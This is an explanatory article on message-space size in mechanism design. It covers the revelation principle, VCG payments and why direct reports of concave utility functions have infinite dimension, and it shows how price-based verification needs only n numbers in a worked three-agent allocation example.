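# Message-Space Size in Mechanism Design: Why Reporting Whole Concave Utility Functions Takes Infinitely Many Numbers, and How Indirect Mechanisms Need Only a Few

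## Mechanisms, messages and an allocation problem to work with

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules for a collective decision when the relevant facts are private knowledge. Auctions, voting systems, tax schemes and markets are rules of this kind. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), much of the early interest was in the communication and computation that different rules require. Incentives became central only after a second paper by Hurwicz in 1972.

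Suppose a planner has a fixed quantity of a divisible good, such as irrigation water, and wants to divide it so as to create the most value. Each person has a curve showing what they would gain from each possible amount, and only they know it. The planner could ask everyone to report their whole curve, but if it may be any continuous concave function, no list of numbers of fixed length can describe every possible curve. A market can often reach the same division with a few numbers per person. The theory of message-space size explains how that is possible, how few numbers are enough, and what the planner gives up by asking for less.

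### Types, messages and outcomes

Each participant, or agent, has a *type*, which is what that agent privately knows. Here, the type is a utility function. An *environment* is a list of types, one for each agent. A mechanism consists of a *message space*, the set of messages that agents may send, and an *outcome rule* that assigns a decision to every combination of messages. In a *direct mechanism*, each message reports a type, truthfully or not. In an *indirect mechanism*, or game form, agents send something else, such as a bid, a demand or a price.

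*Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) retells an example of Maskin's in which a parent wants to split a cake equally between two children, Bill and Mary, who may disagree with the parent about which pieces are equal. The parent has Bill cut and Mary choose. Bill's message is where he cuts, and Mary's is which of the two pieces she takes. A direct mechanism would need each child to report a value for every possible piece.

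Sometimes a direct report is as short as an indirect message. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Each agent's type is a single number, the piano's value to that person. In a double auction both name a price, and they trade halfway between the two if Peter's is higher. A bid is also a single number, so reporting a type takes no more numbers than bidding. But if the type is a curve, reporting it in full can take infinitely many numbers.

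### Predicting the messages

Agents send whatever message serves them best, so a designer needs to predict what they will send. A *dominant strategy* is a message that is best for an agent whatever the others send. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of messages in which each agent's message is best given what the others are sending. Dominance is the safer prediction because an agent with a dominant strategy need not think about anyone else. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that formal justifications of Nash equilibrium usually rely on every agent knowing the whole environment. *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* requires agents to know more than dominance does but less than Nash equilibrium does. Agents know only the probabilities of one another's types, and each sends the message that is best for it on average.

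In the piano example, messages can differ widely from true valuations. Suppose Erika's valuation w and Peter's valuation v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one Bayesian equilibrium, over the range where trade can happen, Erika asks 2w/3 + 1/4 and Peter bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only when v exceeds w by at least 1/4. If the piano is worth 0.3 to Erika and 0.5 to Peter, she asks 0.45, he bids about 0.42, and no sale takes place, even though both could have gained from one.

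A planner's goal is a *social choice rule*, which assigns to each environment the outcome or outcomes the planner wants. A mechanism *partially implements* the rule if in every environment some equilibrium gives a desired outcome. It *fully implements* the rule if, besides, no equilibrium gives an undesired one. (Usage varies. Some authors keep "full" for mechanisms in which every desired outcome is also an equilibrium outcome, a difference that disappears when there is only one desired outcome.)

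The gap between partial and full implementation can be wide. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism for three or more agents who all know the environment. Each agent reports the whole environment, including everyone's type, and the planner disregards a single dissenter. Telling the truth is then a Nash equilibrium because no agent can change the outcome alone, but all agents telling the same lie is also an equilibrium for the same reason.

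### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* makes it possible to look for the best mechanism without searching through every conceivable message space. If any mechanism has an equilibrium that yields the desired outcome in every environment, then there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and yields the same outcomes. Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, for dominant strategies, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the decade.

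The proof takes a few lines. Let g be the outcome rule of the original mechanism, and let sᵢ(tᵢ) be the dominant message of agent i when i's type is tᵢ. Build a direct mechanism with the outcome rule

f(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

Agents now report their types, and the planner works out the messages they would have sent in the original mechanism and applies the old rule. If an agent of type tᵢ could gain by reporting another type tᵢ′, the agent could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending sᵢ(tᵢ′) instead of sᵢ(tᵢ). That would contradict the dominance of sᵢ(tᵢ), so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism. The same argument works for Bayesian equilibrium, except that sᵢ(tᵢ) is then the best message on average rather than whatever the others send.

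In the piano case, the planner would ask Erika and Peter for their true valuations and then shade them using the two formulas above. This construction removes their reason to lie but doesn't improve the outcome, so they would still miss every sale in which the gain is below 1/4.

The revelation principle is useful in proofs. To show that no mechanism can achieve some goal, it is enough to show that no truthful direct mechanism can. According to the Academy's popular summary, economists do not intend direct mechanisms as descriptions of real institutions, and a researcher who has found the best direct mechanism can "translate back" to something more realistic.

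The proof does not address how much agents must communicate. In the original mechanism, agent i worked out sᵢ(tᵢ) privately and sent only the result. In the direct version, the planner does that calculation, so agent i must report tᵢ itself. If sᵢ(tᵢ) was one number and tᵢ is a curve, the direct version replaces a one-number message with a curve. Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, grants that the principle may be correct but calls it "not useful" to anyone looking for mechanisms that require little information. Marschak also notes that direct revelation can reach any goal in a single step, provided that agents follow the rules. It is still wasteful, because the planner collects a great deal of information that the decision never uses. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, notes that an indirect mechanism can run over several rounds, with later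 questions depending on earlier answers, and that this can greatly reduce the burden on everyone.

*Designing Economic Mechanisms* (2006) counts the resources used to run a mechanism separately from those used to produce goods. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, observe that the early literature on message spaces ignored incentives, and that the later literature, relying on the revelation principle, mostly ignored communication. Much of the difficulty with message-space size comes from trying to address communication and incentives together.

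### Nine units and three agents

In a small example, three agents share 9 units of a divisible good. Agent i gets xᵢ units, pays pᵢ in money, and has utility vᵢ(xᵢ) − pᵢ, the value of the allocation minus the payment. Utility of this form is called *quasilinear*. It assumes that paying more doesn't change how much an agent wants the good, and it measures everyone's values in money, so they can be added up. The efficient allocation is then the one with the largest total value.

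Quasilinearity is a strong assumption, but dominant-strategy mechanisms can achieve little without it. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in an ordinary exchange economy, with a broad enough range of possible preferences, no mechanism can make truth-telling a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and always reach an efficient allocation.

The value functions are

vᵢ(x) = 2bᵢ√x, with b = (1, 2, 2).

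These value functions are *concave*, meaning that each further unit adds no more value than the one before. Here, each adds strictly less. The marginal value, the rate at which value rises with quantity, is bᵢ/√xᵢ.

At an efficient allocation in which everyone receives something, all the marginal values must be equal. Otherwise the planner could move a little of the good from an agent with a low marginal value to one with a high marginal value and raise the total. Write λ for the common marginal value. From bᵢ/√xᵢ = λ it follows that xᵢ = bᵢ²/λ². The three amounts must add up to 9, so (1 + 4 + 4)/λ² = 9, which gives λ = 1 and

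x = (1, 4, 4).

The values are 2, 8 and 8, for a total of 18. This is the maximum because the utility functions are concave. Starting from (1, 4, 4), an agent who gives up some of the good loses more than 1 per unit, and an agent who receives it gains less than 1 per unit, so every reallocation lowers the total. By the same algebra, when any group of these agents shares the 9 units efficiently, their total value is 6√(Σbᵢ²), where the sum is over the group.

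If the planner knew that every value function had the form 2b√x, the type would be the single number b, and a direct report would be one number, like a bid for a piano. But as far as the planner knows, each value function could be any concave function, so a direct mechanism has to let agents report any of them.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Asking for the curves is useful only if agents have a reason to report them honestly. If the good is free, agent 2 can claim a b of 10 instead of 2 and get about 8.6 of the 9 units. Charging for each unit at the common marginal value of the reported curves is better, but agent 2 can still gain by lying. An honest agent 2 gets 4 units at a price of 1 and nets 8 − 4 = 4. By claiming a b of 1.6, agent 2 gets only about 3.05 units but lowers the price to about 0.92, and nets 4.19.

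William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that remove the temptation altogether. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism the planner collects reported value functions and picks the allocation x that maximises their sum. In the version with Clarke's payment rule, agent i then pays

pᵢ = (the largest total value the others could have if i were absent) − (the total value the others have at x),

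with both totals taken from the others' reports. The payment is the loss that agent i's presence imposes on everyone else.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here. Agent i's utility is i's own true value at x, plus the others' reported value at x, minus the value the others could have had without i. Agent i's report cannot affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value of the allocation, computed with i's true function and the others' reports. If agent i reports truthfully, the planner maximises exactly this total, so no other report can make agent i better off.

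In the example, the total for a group with one agent missing is 6√(Σbᵢ²). This is 6√8 ≈ 16.97 without agent 1, and 6√5 ≈ 13.42 without agent 2 or agent 3.

| Agent | Units received | Own value | Others' best total without this agent | Others' total at (1, 4, 4) | Payment | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 16.97 | 16 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 13.42 | 10 | 3.42 | 4.58 |
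| 3 | 4 | 8 | 13.42 | 10 | 3.42 | 4.58 |

Claiming 1.6 benefited agent 2 under the simpler pricing rule, but it now costs the agent money, as does any exaggeration. For example, claiming a b of 3 gets the agent 5.8 units but a net utility of only 4.22.

The payments add up to about 7.80, and this money is a known weakness of the mechanism. An outside seller can keep it, but a group with no outsider has no good way to dispose of it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that sharing a surplus among the participants destroys their incentive to tell the truth, and that throwing it away is inefficient.

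The size of the messages depends on which points on the curves the planner needs to know about. To find the allocation (1, 4, 4) and confirm that it is efficient, the planner needs only the marginal values at that point. But these payments depend on the agents' values for divisions that never take place. Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 would have 4.5 units each. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have 1.8 units and agent 3 would have 7.2. So agent 2's payment depends on agent 3's value for 7.2 units, although agent 3 receives 4.

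Suppose agent 3 had no use for more than 5 units, so that its curve was the same up to 5 units and flat after that. The curve is still concave, and the efficient allocation is still (1, 4, 4), because the change lowers the value of some other allocations and raises none. But if agent 2 were absent, agent 3 would now get 5 units and agent 1 the remaining 4, for a total value of 12.94, so agent 2's payment would fall from 3.42 to 2.94. Agent 2's payment therefore depends on how agent 3 values quantities that agent 3 never gets. The planner also can't ask in advance for only the few values that will matter, because which points on each agent's curve matter depends on what the other agents report.

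## Why reporting a whole concave utility function takes infinitely many numbers

If the good came only in whole units, an agent could report its complete utility function with nine numbers, the values of 1 unit, 2 units and so on up to 9. With half units the report would need 18 numbers, and with hundredths of a unit it would need 900. A divisible good has no smallest unit, so no finite list can give the value of every quantity. This does not yet prove that a full report takes infinitely many numbers, because concavity restricts how the values of neighbouring quantities can differ, and a cleverer description might use that restriction to get by with finitely many.

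Economists worried about the length of full reports long before anyone measured it. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal 2006) cites Friedrich Hayek's 1945 critique of central planning. Hayek did not expect a society to coordinate itself by "first communicating all this knowledge to a central board". *Market vs. Design* (Segal 2011) gives the modern example of a supermarket shopper who reports a value for every possible basket and then receives a basket and an invoice. Each additional product doubles the number of possible baskets. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal 2006) calculates that reporting a value for every combination of 30 separate items takes more than a billion numbers.

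A billion is still finite, but Chakravorti (1988), in *Information, Incentives and Rational Expectations*, made a stronger complaint about mechanisms published the year before, in which agents reported their private information as part of their messages. If agents may have continuous and convex preferences, the kind that concave utility functions represent, "this amounts to using an infinite-dimensional message space". Chakravorti added that such mechanisms may be infeasible because communication is costly.

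### Possible messages, bits and dimensions

"Infinitely many" here refers to the number of real numbers in a message. Counting possible messages or bits would not distinguish a utility curve from a bid, because a bid that can be any real number already has infinitely many possible values and can take infinitely many bits to write down.

A bid for Erika's piano can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are already infinitely many possible bids. Curves do not outnumber bids, because set theorists can match continuous functions with real numbers one to one.

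Measuring messages in bits does not distinguish a single bid from a whole curve if messages must be exact. A bid of 1/√2 has an endless decimal expansion, so it takes infinitely many bits, just as a curve does. Bits are useful when there are finitely many types. For example, an agent with one of four possible valuations can report it in two bits.

The *dimension* of a message space is the number of independent real numbers in a message. A bid has dimension one, and a bid with a quantity has dimension two. *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* (Nisan and Segal, 2002) uses a definition that also covers messages that are not lists of numbers. A message space has dimension at least K if some subset of it can be matched one-to-one with K-dimensional space, continuously in both directions. A space that contains such a subset for every K has infinite dimension.

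When agents round their messages, the dimension of those messages affects how many bits they need to send. Nisan and Segal proved in 2006 that if the messages have dimension d, agents can round them and lose at most a share ε of the attainable value by sending about d·log₂(1/ε) bits, when ε is small. (The result assumes that the attainable value has an upper bound and is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount.) Each further decimal place of accuracy therefore takes about 3.3 more bits per dimension. If agents report whole curves, a finite number of bits is still enough for any given accuracy, but as ε shrinks, that number eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of log₂(1/ε).

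### The proof

The claim that a full report has infinite dimension rests on three assumptions.

1. Any continuous concave function is a possible type.
2. The mechanism is direct, so each message reports a type and different types have different messages.
3. The size of a message is its dimension, and the code that turns curves into numbers is continuous, so that a small change in the curve changes the numbers only a little.

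Given these assumptions, no finite list of numbers is long enough to report every concave utility function. For every whole number K, the proof constructs a family of concave functions that no continuous code can describe in fewer than K numbers.

Divide the range from 0 to 9 units into K equal stretches. Let the value start at 0 and rise at the constant rate s₁ over the first stretch, s₂ over the next, and so on, with

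s₁ > s₂ > … > s_K > 0.

The curve consists of K straight segments, each flatter than the one before, so it is continuous and concave. For example, with K = 3 and slopes of 4, 2 and 1, 3 units are worth 12, 6 units are worth 18 and 9 units are worth 21. Each slope can increase or decrease slightly without changing their order, so the slopes are K independent numbers, and different slopes give different curves. If no slope changes by more than δ, no quantity's value changes by more than 9δ.

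Now suppose a continuous code turns every concave function into a list of m numbers, with m smaller than K, and gives different functions different lists. Applied to the K slopes of this family, the code would be a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of K-dimensional space into m-dimensional space, and no such map exists.

For K = 2 and m = 1 the reason is elementary. As we move once around a small circle in the region of possible slope pairs, the code's single number must return to its starting value. Any increase on one part of the circle must be reversed on another, so the number takes some value twice, which means two different curves have the same code.

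For larger K, the proof relies on *invariance of domain*, a theorem L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early 1910s. By this theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of K-dimensional space into K-dimensional space has an open image, meaning it contains every point close enough to any of its points. If m were less than K, we could add K − m zeros to the end of each list of m numbers, which would turn the code into a map of this kind. Every point of its image would then end in a zero, so the image could not contain nearby points that end in another number. This contradicts the theorem, so m is at least K. Since K can be any whole number, no finite m is enough.

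The kinks in these curves make no difference. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints*, who study problems such as sharing the capacity of internet links, allow only strictly concave functions with continuous second derivatives. Smooth families of every dimension are just as easy to find. Start from agent 1's function, 2√x, and add

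a₁x² + a₂x³ + … + a_K x^(K+1).

The second derivative of 2√x is at most −1/54 between 0 and 9 units. If the coefficients are small enough, the sum is still increasing, strictly concave, and smooth at every positive quantity. The K coefficients are independent, so the same proof applies.

Knowing the curve roughly beforehand would not let the planner get by with a shorter report. The coefficients in this family can be as small as one likes, so even if the planner already knows agent 1's value for every quantity to within a millionth, the set of functions that remain possible still has infinite dimension.

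### Generic concave functions

A related claim is that a *generic* concave function, in the topological sense, belongs to no family with finitely many parameters. The distance between two functions here is the largest gap between their values at any quantity. A set of functions is *nowhere dense* if every ball of functions contains a smaller ball that misses the set. A *meagre* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is generic if the functions without it form a meagre set.

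Suppose a family of concave functions has K parameters and, as long as these stay within bounds, changing them moves the curve by at most a fixed multiple of the change. Every formula an economist would normally write down meets this condition, at least away from extreme parameter values. The family has dimension at most K, but every ball of concave functions contains pieces of dimension K + 1, so the family cannot fill any ball. It is therefore meagre. Baire's category theorem then implies that even an infinite sequence of such families, with one parameter, two parameters and so on, leaves out the generic concave function.

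Whether a set of functions is generic does not determine how probable it is. The family 2b√x is meagre, yet a planner may have excellent evidence that every agent's function belongs to it. Generic functions are also close to simple ones, since a piecewise-linear curve with enough segments comes as close as one likes to any concave function. Finite lists of numbers can therefore approximate every type, but they cannot identify every type exactly.

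### When the planner knows the formula

The assumption about possible types is the easiest of the three to dispute, because it describes what the planner doesn't know rather than the agents themselves. A planner who knows that every value function has the form 2b√x needs only b from each agent. If the formula had three unknown constants, each agent would report three numbers.

Economists had reasons other than realism for allowing every continuous function. Holmstrom (1979) recalls a proof by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that only the Groves scheme, the family of payment rules to which VCG belongs, makes truth-telling a dominant strategy in this setting if the possible types include all continuous functions. Holmstrom points out that their proof depends crucially on the set of types being this large, and gives an example of a smaller set, not "smoothly connected", for which other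 schemes may also work. So restricting the possible types can change which mechanisms are truthful, in addition to shortening reports.

Suppose the planner wrongly assumes that every agent's utility has the form 2b√x and accepts only a value of b. Agent 3's true curve is 4√x up to 5 units and flat after that. No value of b describes this curve, so agent 3 has no truthful message to send. If agents 1 and 2 report 1 and 2, agent 3's best message under VCG payments is 2, which brings 4 units. If agent 2 reports 0 instead, a message of 2 would bring 7.2 units, and agent 3 would pay for all of them even though 2.2 are useless. The best message is then about 1.12, which brings exactly 5 units. Agent 3 therefore has no dominant strategy, because the best message depends on what the others send.

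The planner therefore has to weigh the length of the report against the risk of a bad fit. Adding parameters reduces the risk, but no formula with a fixed number of parameters can fit every concave function.

### Choosing an indirect mechanism instead

The revelation principle does not require the planner to use a direct mechanism. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, note that messages in indirect mechanisms "may be quite arbitrary, without any obvious economic significance". They also warn that converting an indirect mechanism into a direct one can do harm. The direct version has a truthful equilibrium with the right outcome, but it may also have untruthful equilibria whose outcomes the original mechanism never produced.

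Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless say that one advantage of direct mechanisms with dominant strategies is that they "economize on information and on computation". They mean a different kind of information from the kind Chakravorti complains about. They explain that the planner need not understand the agents' psychology beyond basic self-interest. A mechanism can require less of that knowledge and still require each agent to send an entire curve.

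The direct form can be wasteful even when types are finite. Segal's 2006 survey has an example in which two agents want one object, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Full revelation takes two bits from each agent, four in all. But agent 1 could just say whether the valuation is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and agent 2 could then announce who gets the object. After "low", agent 2 takes it unless agent 2's own valuation is 0. After "high", agent 2 takes it only with a valuation of 3. The object always goes to an agent with the highest valuation, and the agents have sent two bits instead of four. (The example takes honesty for granted.)

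The saving is much larger with curves. Sinha and Anastasopoulos call VCG mechanisms inappropriate for their problems because agents would have to send entire valuation functions. In their mechanism, each agent sends a demand and one price for each constraint that affects that agent. The division of 9 units has only one constraint, on the total, so each agent would send two numbers even though the types have infinite dimension. The predicted behavior also changes, from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019) gives the general reason for switching to an indirect mechanism when dominant strategies are possible, which is that indirect mechanisms may have lower complexity or "a more natural input language".

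The proof above applies only to direct mechanisms. Finding the fewest numbers that any mechanism could work with requires a different argument, based on fooling sets.

### Packing a curve into one number

Without the requirement of a continuous code, the conclusion is false. A single real number can carry an entire concave function.

An agent can easily pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. To report 0.72 and 0.35, the agent sends 0.7325, and the planner reads the first value from the odd decimal places and the second from the even ones. The method also works for endless decimals and for longer lists. In Marschak's description for Q numbers, the digits of the first go in places 1, Q + 1, 2Q + 1 and so on, those of the second go in places 2, Q + 2, 2Q + 2 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern.

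Encoding a whole curve in a single decimal takes one more step. A continuous function's values at rational quantities determine it everywhere, because there are rational quantities arbitrarily close to every quantity. The rational quantities between 0 and 9 can be put in a numbered list. The agent scales the function's values at these quantities to lie between 0 and 1, writes their decimal expansions one below another, and reads the resulting table along its diagonals, starting with the first digit of the first value, then the second digit of the first value and the first digit of the second, and so on. Each digit has a definite place in the resulting decimal, so the planner can rebuild the whole curve.

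Economists call this *smuggling*. It makes a raw count of numbers meaningless, since every mechanism could then claim to use one number per agent.

With the interleaved code, a small error in the message can cause a large error in the decoded values. The planner decodes 0.5000 as 0.50 and 0.00, but 0.4999 as 0.49 and 0.99, so an error of 0.0001 moves the second value across almost its entire range. A small change in the values can also cause a large change in the message. If the second value is 0 and the first drops from 0.5 to just below 0.5, the message falls from 0.5 to about 0.409. Marschak observes that one can rule out this code by requiring that agents be able to choose messages that vary continuously with their types.

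The *Peano curve* is harder to exclude. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous path that passes through every point of a square. David Hilbert's simpler version divides the square into four smaller squares and visits them in order, so that each shares an edge with the next, spending a quarter of the time in each. Inside each small square the path does the same with four smaller ones, and so on without end. To send two numbers, the agent treats them as the coordinates of a point in the square and reports a time when the path is at that point. The planner follows the path to that time and reads off the coordinates.

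Decoding is now continuous, since a small error in the reported time moves the point only a short distance. Similar paths can fill cubes of any dimension, and even whole sets of functions. If the planner knows an upper limit on marginal values, a theorem of Hans Hahn and Stefan Mazurkiewicz implies that one continuous path passes through every nondecreasing concave function that starts at zero and whose marginal values stay within that limit. A single number can then represent any of these functions, with continuous decoding.

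Encoding, however, is still discontinuous. The path visits some neighbouring points of the square at widely separated times, so an agent whose type changes slightly may have to send a very different message. The earlier argument about the circle shows that no choice of visiting times avoids this. Requiring continuous encoding, as the proof above does, therefore rules out the Peano curve, but requiring only continuous decoding does not. Marschak concludes that a requirement stronger than continuity is needed, such as differentiability. Differentiable decoding is enough because a path with a definite speed at every moment covers no area, so it cannot fill a square.

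Smuggling two coordinates into one number with a Peano curve doesn't save any digits either, because that number must be about twice as long. In Hilbert's version, the path takes a millionth of the total time to fill a patch about a thousandth as wide as the square, so the agent must state the time to about six decimal places to convey both coordinates to three.

### What the regularity conditions exclude

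A *regularity condition* is a continuity or smoothness requirement that rules out smuggling. Economists have used several, and each also rules out some messages that involve no smuggling.

The early literature on message spaces mostly required mechanisms to be *locally threaded*: every environment must have a neighbourhood in which one can pick an acceptable message for each environment so that the message varies continuously. This condition excludes both interleaved digits and the Peano curve. Nisan and Segal object in their 2006 paper that it also excludes announcements of discrete allocations. Suppose Erika values the piano at 0.5 and Peter's valuation rises from just below 0.5 to just above it. The efficient owner changes from Erika to Peter, so a message that names the owner has to jump, and the condition forbids it even though there is nothing suspicious about it.

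Differentiability is stricter and can exclude ordinary demands. An agent whose marginal value for x units is b/√(1 + x) demands b²/λ² − 1 units at a price of λ if b is greater than λ, and nothing otherwise. This demand is continuous in b but has a kink at b = λ, where the agent enters the market. A theorist who requires differentiable messages must either make an exception for such points or keep them out of the model. Sinha and Anastasopoulos, for instance, assume that every agent receives a positive amount at the optimum, to avoid treating corner cases separately.

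Nisan and Segal compare messages by meaning. They treat two messages as close if the sets of environments in which agents accept them are close, and they use this distance to measure the dimension of the message space. A code may use any list of real numbers if its decoding is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that an error in the numbers changes the meaning by at most a fixed multiple of the error. They prove that every such code uses at least as many numbers as the dimension of the message space. The Peano curve is not Lipschitz continuous because an error of h in the time can move the point by about √h, and the ratio √h/h grows without limit as h shrinks. The condition still allows a message to name the owner of a piano, since a finite set of labels adds nothing to the dimension.

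This approach requires the planner to choose a way to measure the distance between types. It also rules out a few harmless codes. An agent who reports b³ instead of b conveys no extra information, but the code is excluded because the planner decodes it with a cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero. This doesn't change how many numbers the agent needs to report, because the agent could report b instead.

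Direct reports of concave functions have infinite dimension under all of these conditions. The choice of condition matters more when economists compare mechanisms that all use finitely many numbers. Walker (1977), in *On the informational size of message spaces*, examined a theorem by Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter that no mechanism allocates resources efficiently with smaller messages than a competitive market. The theorem holds under some definitions of informational size, including the one Walker found most appealing, and fails under others.

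## How prices verify an efficient allocation with finitely many numbers

Mount and Reiter's theorem assumes that agents follow a mechanism's rules whether or not the rules serve their interests. Such agents would truthfully report their entire curves if asked, but the planner can verify that an allocation is efficient with far less information. Someone proposes an allocation and a price, and each agent checks one point on their own curve.

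### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

To define *verification*, Segal imagines an oracle who knows every agent's type, and therefore knows an efficient allocation, but has to prove its efficiency to an outsider who knows none of the types. The oracle announces a message, and each agent accepts or rejects it knowing only their own type. Each message has an outcome attached to it, and two conditions must hold:

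1. In every environment there is at least one message that all agents accept.
2. Whenever all agents accept a message, its outcome is desirable.

Marschak describes a version without an oracle, in which a central agent announces one trial message after another until everyone says yes.

Segal calls verification "patently unrealistic" but uses it to find a lower limit on how much communication realistic mechanisms need. Suppose honest agents find an efficient allocation by exchanging messages over several rounds. An oracle could announce the whole exchange at once, and each agent could accept it if the messages attributed to them were the ones they would have sent. The exchange is then a verifying message, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest verifying message.

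### One price and two quantities

In the example with 9 units and three agents, let the message consist of a price λ and the quantities x₁ and x₂. The third quantity follows, because x₃ = 9 − x₁ − x₂. Agent i accepts if

vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ,

that is, if the agent's marginal value at the proposed quantity equals the price.

With b = (1, 2, 2), the oracle announces a price of 1 and quantities of 1 and 4. Agent 1 gets 1 unit, where its marginal value is 1/√1 = 1, and agents 2 and 3 get 4 units each, where theirs is 2/√4 = 1. All three accept because their marginal values equal the price. If the oracle had instead announced equal shares of 3 units at the same price, all three would have rejected the message, since agent 1's marginal value would be 0.58 and the other two agents' would be 1.15.

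Each agent has checked one slope at one point, yet their agreement proves that no other division of the 9 units has a higher total value. The reason is that a concave curve never rises above its tangent. If agent i accepts, then for every other quantity yᵢ

vᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(xᵢ) + λ(yᵢ − xᵢ).

Adding these inequalities over the three agents gives

Σvᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ Σvᵢ(xᵢ) + λ(Σyᵢ − Σxᵢ).

Both allocations use exactly 9 units, so the last term is zero, and the new total is no higher than the old one.

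Equal shares, which give each agent 3 units, illustrate the argument. The tangents cap the value of 3 units at 2 + 2 = 4 for agent 1 and at 8 − 1 = 7 each for agents 2 and 3. These upper bounds add up to 18, the total value of the proposed allocation. The true values are 3.46, 6.93 and 6.93, which add up to 17.32.

The proof uses nothing else about the curves. Agent 3 would accept the same message if they had no use for more than 5 units, or if they had any other concave utility function whose slope at 4 units is 1. These functions form an infinite-dimensional set, but a finite message can work for all of them because the slope of a concave function at one point limits its value at every other quantity. Without concavity, the tangent may cut through the curve, and then the local test doesn't prove that the allocation is efficient.

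The test needs a small change where a curve has a kink or an agent receives nothing. At a kink, the agent accepts any price between the slopes on either side. An agent who receives nothing accepts any price at or above their marginal value at zero. In both cases the line with slope λ that touches the curve at xᵢ still lies on or above the curve, so the proof is unaffected. Under all these rules, agent i accepts if xᵢ is a quantity the agent would choose to buy at a price of λ per unit. The combinations of good and payment available to an agent at that price form the agent's *budget set*, and by accepting, the agent confirms that this set contains nothing better than the proposal.

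When utility functions are continuous and concave, every efficient allocation has a price at which all agents accept it. With n agents, n numbers are therefore enough to verify an efficient allocation: one price and n − 1 quantities.

The good can come from producers instead of a fixed stock. In this case, which Maskin sets out in *Transmission T-026*, the aim is to maximise the buyers' total benefit minus the producers' total cost. Each producer accepts if its marginal cost at the proposed output equals the price, and the message includes one more quantity for each producer.

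### Why the price cannot be left out

Two numbers describe the allocation the planner wants, but the message also needs the price. Suppose the agents' b values were (2, 4, 4) instead of (1, 2, 2). Every curve would be twice as high, and the efficient allocation would still be (1, 4, 4). If the message contained only the allocation, all agents would have to accept it in both environments.

Because each agent sees only its own type, if agent 1 accepts a message when its b is 2, and agents 2 and 3 accept the same message when theirs are 2, then all three accept it when b = (2, 2, 2). The agents are then identical and should get 3 units each, for a total value of 20.78, but the allocation (1, 4, 4) is worth only 20. So the agents cannot accept the same message in both of the original environments. The price distinguishes the two environments, since it is 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

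The same reasoning applies to every pair of environments in the family 2bᵢ√x. Let b and b′ be two lists of positive numbers, and suppose all agents accept the same message in both. Let x be the allocation attached to it. Everyone receives something under x, because the marginal value of the first sliver is unlimited. Since x is efficient in both environments, there are two numbers λ and λ′ such that, for every agent i,

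bᵢ/√xᵢ = λ and b′ᵢ/√xᵢ = λ′.

Now consider a mixture in which agent 1 has b′₁ and the other agents have their values from b. All of them still accept, because each agent's decision depends only on their own type. So x must be efficient in the mixture as well, and agents 1 and 2 must have equal marginal values there:

b′₁/√x₁ = b₂/√x₂.

The left side is λ′ and the right side is λ, so λ = λ′. Then bᵢ = λ√xᵢ = b′ᵢ for every agent, so b and b′ are the same environment.

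Different environments in this family therefore need different messages, and the family has n dimensions, one for each bᵢ. It follows that the message space has at least n dimensions only if the mechanism also satisfies a regularity condition, because otherwise the oracle could encode all n numbers in one. Either of two conditions from the literature is enough. Nisan and Segal require the decoding to be Lipschitz continuous, and a Lipschitz continuous map cannot raise the dimension of a set. The other condition is that the mechanism is locally threaded. Since no two environments share a message, such a mechanism gives a continuous one-to-one map from a piece of n-dimensional space into the message space, and Brouwer's theorem then rules out fewer than n dimensions.

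So n numbers are sufficient and necessary, and in the example n is 3. The lower bound for the family 2b√x also applies to the set of all concave functions, because a mechanism that works for every concave function must also work for this family. Within the family, using prices doesn't reduce the count, since reporting the n values of b directly also takes n numbers.

Marschak reports a variant from his 1996 work with Ishikida in which the amount available is also private knowledge. One person in a firm knows the stocks of L resources, and n − 1 managers know what their own activities can earn. A price mechanism uses nL numbers, and a family of square-root profit functions shows that no suitably smooth mechanism uses fewer. In the example with 9 units, if the supply were known only to a storekeeper, there would be four people and one resource, so the message would need a fourth number.

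### Fooling sets

Computer scientists call a set of environments a *fooling set* if no two of them can share an accepted message. Economists say that such a set has the *uniqueness property*. Marschak notes that the two fields developed the idea independently. The message space must be at least as large as any fooling set, so researchers seeking a lower bound look for a large fooling set that is simple enough to analyse.

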